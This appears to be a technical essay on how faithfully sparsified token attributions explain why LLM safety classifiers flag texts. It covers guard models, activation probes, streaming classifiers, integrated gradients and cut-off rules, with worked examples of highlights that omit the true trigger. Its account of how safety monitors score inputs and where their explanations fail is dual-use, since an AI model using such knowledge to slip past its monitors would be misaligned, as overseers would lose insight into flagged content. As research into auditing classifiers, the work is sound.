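# Faithfulness of sparsified token attributions in explaining safety classifier flags

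## Safety classifiers, their flags and explanations by highlighted words

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Companies that run large language models (LLMs) place one beside the main model. A flag is the classifier's decision that a text is unsafe, and it can stop an answer or send the request to a weaker model. The flag does not show which words caused it. Explanation tools try to show this by scoring how much each word, or piece of a word, contributed to the decision and highlighting only the highest-scoring ones. The highlights can mislead if they leave out the words that mattered.

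Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an LLM with unusually strict safety classifiers, on 9 June 2026. The next day, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a less capable model, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and expected many false positives (flags on harmless texts). It had since retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related downgrades by about 85% in the company's tests.

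The question has one content word, so a tool that highlighted "protein" would look right to everybody. It would probably be right, but this is not certain, because text that the user never typed can also cause a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. When the input is thirty pages long, a reader can't reliably guess which words caused the flag.

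### What goes in and what comes out

Every classifier of this kind starts from tokens, the words or parts of words into which software splits a text, and computes a logit, a raw score that can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88. The classifier flags the text when this score passes a decision threshold that the operator picks. Classifiers compute the logit from the tokens in three main ways.

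The smallest classifiers are encoders, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and don't generate text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents one called LEG, in sizes from 22 to 304 million parameters. The encoder produces a vector h_i for each token, which also reflects the token's context. A pooling layer gives each vector a weight α_i and adds up the weighted vectors, v = Σ α_i h_i. A final layer turns v into two logits, z_safe and z_unsafe. The probability of "unsafe" is σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), so this is equivalent to a single sigmoid output.

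A guard model is a safety classifier built from an LLM. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one that receives instructions, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and then generates "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" as its verdict. An LLM generates each token by first assigning a logit to every token in its vocabulary, so a tool that needs a number instead of a word can take the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe" at the verdict's position.

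Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts the middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. F1 scores combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe texts that the classifier catches. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest version's F1 score was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it was 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The choice of mode can decide whether the classifier flags a borderline text, so an explanation has to start from the mode the operator used.

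A probe needs no separate pass over the text because it works on the main LLM's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway as it processes each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form of a probe as p = σ(W·ψ_t + b), where ψ_t holds the activations at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The paper's production system, from Anthropic, runs such a probe on all traffic. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. In a one-month trial, about 5.5% of traffic passed the first threshold and 0.05% was flagged. An explanation computed from the probe alone would account for only part of any of those flags.

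Where to set the threshold is a policy choice. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the mid-sized version of LEG caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts, but only 54% of its flags were correct. Islam and Surdeanu raised its F1 from 67% to 75% by changing only the threshold. By contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company deliberately flags, knowing they are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Something still causes the classifier to flag a request in that margin, even if no word in the text is harmful.

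The threshold also determines what counts as the trigger, the words whose removal or replacement would have prevented the flag. Suppose a text scores 0.93, and deleting one phrase lowers the score to 0.70. That phrase is a trigger if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5, because the classifier would then have flagged the text even without it.

### Who needs to know the words

Islam and Surdeanu focus on safety reviewers, auditors and subject experts, who may need to check that a block complies with company policy or the law. These people care about the individual case, whereas an engineer tracing false positives cares more about what many wrong flags have in common. Anthropic fixed its biology classifier largely by rewriting the rules behind the training data to exempt benign uses in detail, and that work presumably goes faster if the engineer knows which harmless phrases triggered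 the old version. A user whose message was flagged may want to appeal or just get an answer. Anthropic advises users to edit the message and try again, but a user who doesn't know what triggered the flag has to guess what to edit.

Developers today receive little information about why a classifier flagged a request. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of the company's developer documentation, the response to a declined request includes a policy category such as "bio" or "cyber" and a short written explanation. Sometimes both are empty, and no field lists the words that caused the flag. According to the same documentation, benign work can trigger most of the categories. The open guard models Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma have no built-in explanations, as Islam and Surdeanu point out. Anyone who wants to know which words caused a flag must compute them afterwards.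 Gradient methods for doing this require access to the classifier's internals, which the operator has but the user of a hosted model does not.

### Word scores and the cut

A token attribution is a number meant to measure how much an input token contributed to the classifier's score. A positive number means the token pushed the score towards "unsafe". Gradient methods compute the attribution from how fast the score would change if the token's vector shifted slightly.

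A prompt of 2,000 tokens yields 2,000 such numbers, and few tools show them all. Sparsification, or the cut, sets all but some of them to zero. The tokens whose scores remain are the kept tokens, and the rest are the remainder. The reasons for cutting are practical. Most tokens in a long input get small scores, many of those scores are noise that would change under slightly different settings, and a reviewer with a queue of flags can take in only a handful of words per case. However, a small score doesn't guarantee that a token was unimportant to the flag.

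### Running scores are something else

A streaming classifier scores a response at each token while the main model is still writing it, so that the operator can stop the response midway. The score at token t estimates whether the exchange is harmful given everything up to t. The token at which the score crosses the threshold therefore shows when the flag arose, but the scores don't measure how much each token contributed to it.

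The word at which a running score jumps may not be the only word that caused the flag. In the question "How do I kill my neighbour?", a good running score might stay low at "kill", since the sentence could still turn out to be about a computer process, and jump at "neighbour". Yet replacing "kill" with "thank" would also have prevented the flag. An attribution computed over the finished sentence can credit both words, whereas the running score assigns the whole jump to "neighbour".

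Smoothing delays the jump further. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels for whole exchanges rather than individual words, and averaged its logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that one stray spike would not flag a text. They also gave more weight in training to the positions with the highest logits, which lets the score stay low through a harmless opening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the raw logit jumps from −4 to +4 at some token and stays there. After k tokens at the new level, the average is (4k − 4(16 − k))/16, or k/2 − 4. If the threshold is a probability of 0.5, which is a logit of zero, the flag comes at k = 8, seven tokens after the jump, on a word that may have nothing to do with it. In live use, a moving average that favours recent tokens replaces the fixed window, but it lags too.

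The streaming version of Qwen3Guard shows the difference more clearly because of how its training data was labelled. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a search for the first token at which each unsafe response became unsafe. Several models wrote continuations from every point in the response. A token qualified if at least 85% of the continuations from it were unsafe or controversial and a separate LLM, judging the text up to that point, agreed. The first such token and every token after it received the response's label. A high score on the word "the" forty tokens later is therefore correct output for this classifier, though it would make no sense as an attribution.

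### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision, which for a flag means how well the highlighted words match what the classifier relied on. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg were most worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might receive a prediction of reoffending along with a convincing but wrong account of how the model reached it.

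They also imagined a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. So neither user satisfaction nor user performance measures faithfulness. Agreement with words that a person has marked in advance doesn't measure it either, because the marks record what that person thinks the model should use. If a reviewer agrees with a highlight on "protein", this shows that the highlight matches the reviewer's own guess.

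Islam and Surdeanu ran both kinds of evaluation. To measure plausibility, they compared highlighted words with labels written by an LLM, GPT-4o-mini. They tested LEG against methods including LIME and SHAP, two older methods that score words by removing or masking some of them and recording the change in output. For LIME, they made 1,500 altered copies of each prompt and limited the analysis to the 25 most informative words. For both LIME and SHAP, they chose the cutoff that best matched the LLM's labels. On the AEGIS2.0 prompts, SHAP reached an F1 of 46% at best and LEG 80%. Islam and Surdeanu took this as a sign that after-the-fact methods are less effective. But LEG had trained on labels of the same kind, and the gap is weak evidence of which method tracked its classifier more closely.

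Their other test does bear on faithfulness. They masked the words that LEG had marked most confidently as unsafe and ran the classifier again. On AEGIS2.0, masking the top three words cut the large model's F1 from 87.75% to 37.8%, which is good evidence that the model relied on them. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the F1 of the version trained for it fell only from 87.97% to 77.68%. To score that high, the classifier must still have caught at least 63% of the unsafe prompts, so for most of them the remaining words were enough to cause the flag. LEG's highlights come from a trained word-labeller rather than from gradients, so this figure can't be assumed to hold for gradient-based highlights, but it shows how much the result can vary between two datasets for one method.

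This fits the view of Jacovi and Goldberg that faithfulness is a matter of degree, which may differ from one task or input to the next. There is still no agreed way to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, describes this as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that can disagree across tasks and models. Removal remains a common proxy, and *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) uses it as a criterion for attributions over long conversations. Removing the highly scored evidence should weaken the unsafe behaviour, which in that paper is the assistant's reply rather than a classifier's flag.

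Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map over a text as a claim that some parts mattered more than others, which one can test by erasing those parts. A sparsified heat-map also implies that the words it leaves out did not matter much. This second claim is easier to overlook because a reader who sees only a short list of words has no reason to think about the missing ones. When Islam and Surdeanu had one human expert mark 150 prompts, most of the disagreements with GPT-4o-mini were about where a phrase ends. The LLM tended to mark "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone". A tool that keeps only "kill" gives the same display for "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?", both of which are examples from their paper.

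No published study appears to have directly measured how often a tool discards the phrase that caused the flag when it uses a guard model's gradient scores to decide which tokens to drop. Evidence on whether this can happen has to come from how the scores are computed and how the tool drops tokens, from tests on individual flags, and from results on other models and methods.

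## Computing a score for each token

Every gradient method explains a single number, f. For a guard model, f can be the logit difference z = z_unsafe − z_safe at the verdict position or the probability p = σ(z). Although p always increases with z, the choice between them can determine whether a tool shows any words.

### The logit difference or the probability

The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to a token's vector is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The sigmoid is nearly flat when p is close to 1, so small changes to the text hardly change the probability of a confident flag.

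The factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't change the ranking. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Jacobian Scopes* about two other scoring methods, which differ only by a factor that all tokens share. A tool that keeps the ten highest-scoring tokens, or every token with at least a fifth of the top score, will show the same tokens for either target.

With a fixed absolute threshold, however, a tool that scores tokens on the probability scale would highlight many words for borderline flags and none for the clearest ones. Suppose the tool keeps every token that scores above 0.05, and one token in each of two flagged texts contributes 1.5 to the logit difference. In the first text p is 0.88, so the token scores about 0.16 and the tool keeps it. In the second text p is 0.999, so the token scores 0.0015 and the tool drops it, probably along with every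 other token. With the logit difference as the target, both tokens score 1.5 and the tool keeps both.

Rounding can make this worse. Many LLMs run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which any value between about 0.998 and 1 rounds to exactly 1. If the software computes p in this format and p falls in that range, 1 − p is zero, every token scores zero, and even the ranking is lost.

Log-probabilities have a milder form of the problem. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Captum, an open-source library. When the user names an output, such as the word "unsafe", Captum explains its log-probability, log p. With only two labels, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, so it also nearly vanishes for a confident flag. Captum accepts custom functions of the logits, so a user can supply the logit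 difference instead.

The "unsafe" logit alone is a poor target because some words raise the logits of both labels without changing the verdict. Subtracting the "safe" logit cancels this shared increase. The model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a third label, "controversial", so the target depends on the operator's mode. In strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, a reasonable target is log(e^z_unsafe + e^z_controversial) − z_safe. In loose mode, which treats it as safe, the target is z_unsafe − log(e^z_safe + e^z_controversial).

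### Three formulas

Tokens are discrete, so a token such as "kill" can't be changed by a small amount. Gradient methods therefore use embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens before any other processing. Let x_i be the embedding of token i, and g_i the gradient of f with respect to it. Both are lists of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. One forward pass computes f, and one backward pass computes g_i for all tokens at once. In an example that Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues timed on a single graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

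The simplest score is the gradient norm, ‖g_i‖, which is the length of the gradient vector. It measures how much f changes per unit of distance when x_i moves slightly in the direction that changes f most. A norm is never negative, so a word that moves the verdict towards "safe" can score as highly as one that moves it towards "unsafe". In "How do I kill a Python process?", "Python" might get a high norm because it makes the question harmless.

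Gradient times input, g_i · x_i, is a signed dot product that estimates how much f would fall if x_i shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant on the way. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, used it to study why chat models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. They split each request into a background sentence and a question and compared the scores of the two parts. Of four versions of one model, only the one they had trained to reason about consequences gave clearly more positive scores to the question.

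The assumption of a constant gradient often fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though x is the only input that could have raised the output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for an input without content, to the actual input x:

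IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the correct answer. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_k g_i(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

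With one step and a baseline of zeros, this reduces to the plain gradient method, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out.

### What the scores add up to

The IG scores of all tokens sum to f(x) − f(x′). As α goes from 0 to 1, each embedding moves at the constant rate x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule f changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · g_i. The integral of this rate along the path equals both the total change in f and the sum of the IG scores.

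A linear classifier doesn't need the integral, because its gradient is the same everywhere. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applies this to a linear probe that reads an LLM's activations. For two matched transcripts, it multiplies each of the probe's 2,560 coefficients by the difference between the transcripts in that dimension. The products sum exactly to the difference in the logit, before the sigmoid. These scores are for activation dimensions, and converting them to scores for words requires going back through the rest of the LLM, which is not linear.

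The sum gives meaning to the kept share, which is the fraction of the attribution mass on the kept tokens. Suppose that the logit difference is 4 for a flagged text and −1 for the baseline. The IG scores then sum to 5, for example 6.5 in positive scores and −1.5 in negative ones. If 3.9 of the 6.5 is on the kept tokens, the kept share is 60%, and the other 2.6 logits of push towards "unsafe" come from words that the reader can't see. One can also compute a percentage from gradient norms, but their total doesn't correspond to anything in the classifier's output.

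Even with IG, the kept share does not predict the effect of deleting the other tokens. IG's path moves all the tokens from the baseline to the input together, so a token's score depends on the values of the others. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to the first input, although setting the second to zero would also reduce the output to zero.

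The choice of target also affects IG more than it affects a single gradient. The factor p(1 − p) changes along the path, so IG on the probability gives most weight to the stretch where p is near 0.5 and can rank tokens differently from IG on the logit difference. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), a study of needless refusals, applied IG to the output probability and divided each score by the word's frequency in English. The division suits the study's aim of finding unusual words that trigger such refusals. In an explanation of a flag, it would lower the scores of common words whether or not the classifier relied on them, and the scores would no longer sum to the change in probability between the baseline and the input.

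### Baselines and steps

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector would stand for a word with no importance. They acknowledge that no real text has such embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary LLMs, which generate one token at a time, aren't trained to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information. The model in that paper is trained to fill in masked tokens, so its baseline can be the mask token, which it has seen throughout training. Encoders trained in a similar way can use their mask tokens too, but most guard models don't have this option. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts in LLMs, instead uses the embedding of a single space. A space is a real token,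 but a prompt made up of hundreds of spaces is also unlike most training text.

Running the classifier on the baseline is useful because it shows how much of the output the IG scores leave out. If a guard model returns a logit difference of +1 for blank content, the IG scores for a text with a difference of +4 will account for only 3. The remaining 1 comes from the model's bias towards "unsafe" and isn't attributable to any highlighted word.

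The number of steps, m, is easier to choose because the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of that difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the true difference is 5 and the scores add up to 4.2, the error is 16% and m is too small. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Recent studies of LLMs tend to use few steps. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* used 32 and *AxBench* used 50. A small error shows only that the integral is accurate, and the baseline may still be a poor choice.

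### Propagation methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with f at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this with each unit's share, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. Its rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer. A recent version, AttnLRP, adds rules for attention, the mechanism by which LLMs combine information from different tokens. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to find which parts of a prompt most influenced the code that an LLM wrote.

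*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes two of these rules. When the network multiplies two quantities, each gets half of the relevance. The rule for the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights, does not preserve total relevance, so a kept share based on AttnLRP is only roughly a share of f.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as the input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute, about the same as gradient times input. However, it needs specialised software that replaces the standard backward step in every layer. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, because the scores depend on how each network is implemented. How much this matters in practice for a given guard model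 would have to be tested.

### From vectors to words

IG and gradient times input produce d numbers per token, one for each embedding dimension. Adding them up, as the dot products above do, preserves both the sign and the overall sum. *AxBench* adds up their absolute values instead. If a token's dimensions contribute +3.0 and −2.9, the plain sum is 0.1 but the absolute sum is 5.9, so a token with almost no net effect could rank at the top. Absolute values are reasonable for finding tokens that the model is sensitive to. But someone reading a flag wants to know what pushed the score up, and absolute values can highlight words that pushed it down.

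LLM tokenizers also split many words into pieces. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, "spending" might become "sp" and "ending", and a highlight on "ending" alone would confuse readers. Summing the pieces' scores preserves the total but favours words with many pieces. Averaging removes that advantage but can give a low score to a long chemical name in which one piece scores high and five score near zero. Since the kept share depends on the total, summing is the better default. The pieces have to be merged before the cut, or part of a word may be kept while the rest goes into the remainder.

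The same arithmetic works for phrases. Huang and colleagues averaged scores over whole sections of a prompt so that long sections would not score higher just because of their length. This average is suitable for comparing sections, but it doesn't measure how much each section contributed in total.

### Policy text and chat templates

A guard model's policy text (its instructions and categories) and the chat template (the markers that separate the speakers' turns) also get scores. The word "weapons" in the policy may well score higher than anything the user typed, and telling the user this would be useless. A token's position also affects its score. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues saw raised scores for the earliest tokens in one example and put them down to attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

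One solution is to compute all the scores and then set those of the policy and template to zero. This is simple, but the remaining scores no longer sum to f(x) − f(x′), because the deleted scores made up part of that difference. Normalising afterwards can hide how much was removed. Huang and colleagues left out template and special tokens and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, so the result would look the same whether the template had held 2% of the relevance or 50%.

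With IG, it is neater to leave the policy and template unchanged in the baseline and blank only the user's text. For an unchanged token, x_i − x′_i is zero, so its score is exactly zero. The scores of the user's tokens then sum to the difference between the guard's output on the full prompt and its output with the user's text blanked out, which is the quantity a reviewer wants to divide among those tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) treats an encoder's special tokens this way, and Sundararajan and colleagues did the same with the start and end markers in their translation example.

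### Verdicts that follow reasoning

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, so the first generated token is the wrong place to measure. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models harmful requests and sampled many answers. Most began with a word like "Okay", even when the model went on to refuse.

They also computed IG for the logit of "Okay" minus the logit of "Sorry". In a request for a detailed bomb-making tutorial, most of the attribution mass fell on words like "Write" and "tutorial" and on a line break, and "bomb" received much less than it did in an ordinary chat model. Across a benchmark of harmful requests, the highest-scoring instruction or formatting token scored on average 3.3 times as high as the highest-scoring harmful token when the reasoning model eventually refused, and 3.5 times as high when it complied.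 Because these ratios are so close, the scores explain the opening word but little about the eventual decision. These were chat models rather than safety classifiers, but a guard that opens its reasoning with a stock phrase would presumably give similar results.

The target should therefore be the logit difference at the verdict, after the reasoning. But the gradient at that position treats the reasoning text as fixed, so it measures how the user's words affect the verdict given that reasoning and misses how they affect the reasoning. If the word "precursor" led the guard to write "the user is asking about weapons", and the verdict followed from that sentence, much of the score may go to the sentence. An explanation can show the high-scoring reasoning tokens separately, but it shouldn't present them as the user's words. Measuring how the user's words affect the reasoning requires changing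 the input and letting the guard reason again.

### A documented recipe

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, describe a procedure that carries over to guard models almost unchanged. They wanted to know which words lead a small LLM to conclude that a text comes from a test rather than from real use. Like a guard, the LLM reads a text inside a set of instructions and returns a one-word verdict. They applied the procedure to two models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, on 300 prompts:

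1. Wrap the text in instructions to answer with exactly one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment".
2. Take as f the difference between the logits of these two words at the last position of the prompt.
3. Use all-zero embeddings as the baseline and average the gradients over 50 steps between the baseline and the real embeddings.
4. Set the gradients of the wrapper instructions to zero, so that only tokens in the text itself can score.
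5. Multiply the averaged gradients by the embeddings and sum over the dimensions, which leaves one signed score per token.

They then pooled the scores across prompts, dropping tokens that appeared fewer than three times, to build a dictionary of words that push towards each verdict. Someone explaining a single flag can skip this step. For a guard model, the two words in step 2 become "unsafe" and "safe", and the policy text replaces the wrapper. Replacing step 4 with a baseline that leaves the wrapper intact would also be better. Otherwise, prompts early in the path contain almost no trace of the instructions, so the model has little information about the task.

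In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens held about 70% of the attribution signal, against about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. A tool that always kept 5% of tokens would therefore omit about 30% of the signal for Mini and 55% for Medium. There is some evidence that the scores identified words that affected the verdict. When an LLM rewrote 200 prompts using the dictionary, the verdict flipped for 59.5% of them on Phi-3 Mini and 48% on Phi-3 Medium. But the rewrites changed each prompt's whole framing and may have removed cues that IG had missed.

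### Removing one token at a time

An alternative to gradients is to mask each token in turn, run the classifier again and record how far f falls. For a text of L tokens this takes L + 1 forward passes, one for the original and one for each masked version. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this approach to find the words that make reasoning models refuse. They replace each token of a request with a neutral mask and measure the change in the average log-probability of the tokens in a reference refusal. They hold the model's reasoning fixed, so they too miss any effect a word has by changing the reasoning. They take the absolute value of the change, which discards its direction, and average the result over three versions of the prompt with different amounts of template around it. For guard models, the signed change in the logit difference would be more informative.

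Masking measures the classifier's actual output on an altered text, whereas a gradient extrapolates from tiny changes. It also needs only the classifier's scores, so an outside auditor can use it without access to the weights. But a masked text may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Masking tokens one at a time can also miss their joint effects, as Miglani and colleagues warn. For example, if either of two phrases is enough for a flag, masking only one changes the score little.

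Masking tokens one at a time takes more passes as the text gets longer. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001 forward passes, whereas IG with 50 steps needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes at any length. At the speeds that Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues measured for their example, masking would take about 138 seconds, IG 5 seconds and a single gradient a tenth of a second. All three would take longer with a long prompt and a large guard, and running passes in parallel would shorten the wait, but the ratios give a fair idea of the difference. Masking whole words or sentences takes fewer passes but gives less detail. Another compromise is to compute gradient scores for every token and mask only the tokens that score highest. This can expose a highlighted word that had no effect, but it can't find a cause of the flag that the gradient ranked low.

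## Choosing which tokens to keep

Once every token has a score, a tool must select which tokens to show. Let a_i be the score of word i after word pieces are merged, and let M, the attribution mass, be the sum of the positive scores. Different selection rules can produce displays that share no words, even from the same scores.

For example, a user might write, "My aunt's poison garden is lovely. How do I get into her account without her knowing?" Suppose the classifier is additive, meaning each word adds a fixed amount to the logit regardless of the other words. "Poison" adds 1.0. Each of the seven words from "get" to "knowing" adds 0.35, for a total of 2.45. The other eight words add nothing, and the bias is −1.5. The logit is 1.0 + 2.45 − 1.5 = 1.95, a probability of about 0.88, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags the message. The seven-word phrase is the trigger, because deleting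 it would prevent the flag, whereas deleting "poison" would not.

With a baseline of zeros, gradient times input and IG both recover these amounts exactly, so any fault in the display comes from the cut. Seven common rules, at ordinary settings, give these results:

| Rule | What it keeps | Kept in the example | Kept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed top-k | the k highest scores (k = 5) | "poison" and four phrase words | 70% |
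| Top percentage | the ρL highest scores of L words, rounded up (ρ = 10%, L = 16) | "poison" and one phrase word | 39% |
| Absolute threshold | a_i ≥ c (c = 0.3) | "poison" and the whole phrase | 100% |
| Fraction of the maximum | a_i ≥ β · max a_j (β = 0.5) | "poison" | 29% |
| Share of the mass | the fewest top scores that sum to at least γM (γ = 80%) | "poison" and six phrase words | 90% |
| Local peaks | a_i > a_(i−1), a_i > a_(i+1) and a_i > the mean score | "poison" | 29% |
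| Whole spans | the span with the highest sum of a_i | the whole phrase | 71% |

### Counting tokens

A fixed k is the easiest rule to explain, and it makes every display the same length. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists values used in earlier research, from 1 or 2, for finding known cues in a controlled experiment, to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length in one dataset. Kamp and colleagues object that a fixed k ignores the gaps between scores. It can drop a word that scores almost as high as the last one kept, or fill the display with words that barely matter. In the example, seven phrase words have the same score, but k = 5 keeps only four of them, chosen by something arbitrary such as word order. The reader would then see "poison", "get", "into", "her" and "account", which is at least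 a usable clue. With k = 2, the reader would see only "poison" and "get".

A very small k also risks leaving out the harmful words. When Yang and colleagues computed IG scores for chat models' choice between opening with "Okay" and opening with "Sorry", the highest-ranked harmful word had an average rank between 3.7 and 5.6, depending on the model and on whether it eventually refused. Showing only the top three words would probably have left out every harmful word in many of these requests. These scores explain the choice of an opening word, not a classifier's verdict, but the top three words for a verdict may be no better.

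Keeping a top percentage of words shows more words for longer texts, on the assumption that longer texts have more words that matter. When that assumption is wrong, the rule can keep too few words or too many. If the user added 64 neutral words to the example, the message would have 80 words and the 10% rule would keep eight, exactly the ones with positive scores. The display would become complete because of text that the classifier ignores. With another 80 neutral words, the rule would keep 16, half of them irrelevant.

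*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) tests percentage cut-offs on LLMs that answer questions from retrieved documents. Cut-offs from 3% to 20% agreed about equally well with human annotations of which sources supported an answer. The exact cut-off probably matters less in this task than in others, since one kept token can be enough to identify a document.

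Keeping a fixed percentage of tokens is less safe when the meaning depends on a combination of words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a long film review labelled negative, where the decisive phrase was "very little positive". With the top 10% of tokens highlighted, the Grad-ELLM attribution method showed the phrase. Other methods tended to highlight "positive" or words near it, and "positive" alone suggests the opposite label. This is one chosen example, so it shows that the failure can occur in an LLM but not how often.

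### Cutting before averaging

An early example of deliberate thresholding comes from work on images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) added a thresholding step before the averaging and called the result Sparsified SmoothGrad. In each noisy copy, the top fraction τ of the elements (the colour values of the pixels) gets a 1 and every other element gets a 0. An element's final score is therefore the fraction of copies in which it got a 1.

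Levine and colleagues wanted to protect explanations from tampering. Other researchers had shown that a tiny change to an image can scramble its gradient map without changing its label. Levine and colleagues proved that, if the gap between high-ranked and low-ranked scores is wide enough, a minimum number of the top elements must stay at the top after any change up to a given size. This guarantee was too weak to be useful for ordinary SmoothGrad but became meaningful with the cut. It also required 8,192 noisy copies instead of the usual 50, which would be a lot of computation for a guard model.

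Applied to the example with τ at a quarter, the method would keep four words in each copy. If small amounts of noise break the ties at random, "poison" is kept in every copy and each phrase word in about three out of seven. The averaged scores are 1.0 for "poison" and 0.43 for each phrase word, so the phrase words are equal again and their scores no longer depend on word order. But stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. With τ at one sixteenth, every copy would keep only "poison", and the display would be perfectly stable but omit the trigger.

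The usual argument for thresholding is that it removes noise. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that thresholding SmoothGrad maps removes their noisy components and keeps the important parts, such as a bird's head and neck. People judge those parts important, so this is evidence of plausibility.

### Setting a bar for the score

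An absolute threshold has a clear meaning when the scores are on the logit scale. With c = 0.3, every kept word raised the logit by at least 0.3, in any text. The threshold can also leave the display empty, which is informative if a flag came from many small contributions. But scores tend to shrink as texts get longer, as Kamp and colleagues point out. If the user had needed 14 words for the same request, each scoring 0.175, the threshold would have kept "poison" and dropped the entire request.

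Setting the threshold at a fraction of the maximum score means that multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change which words are kept. However, a single high score then determines the threshold for all the other words. If the aunt had a rose garden instead, the maximum would be 0.35 and the half-of-maximum rule would keep all seven phrase words. With "poison" in the text, the rule drops them even though their scores are the same. Lowering β to 0.35 restores them, but no value of β keeps the phrase without also keeping "poison". The same is true of any rule that selects single words in order of score.

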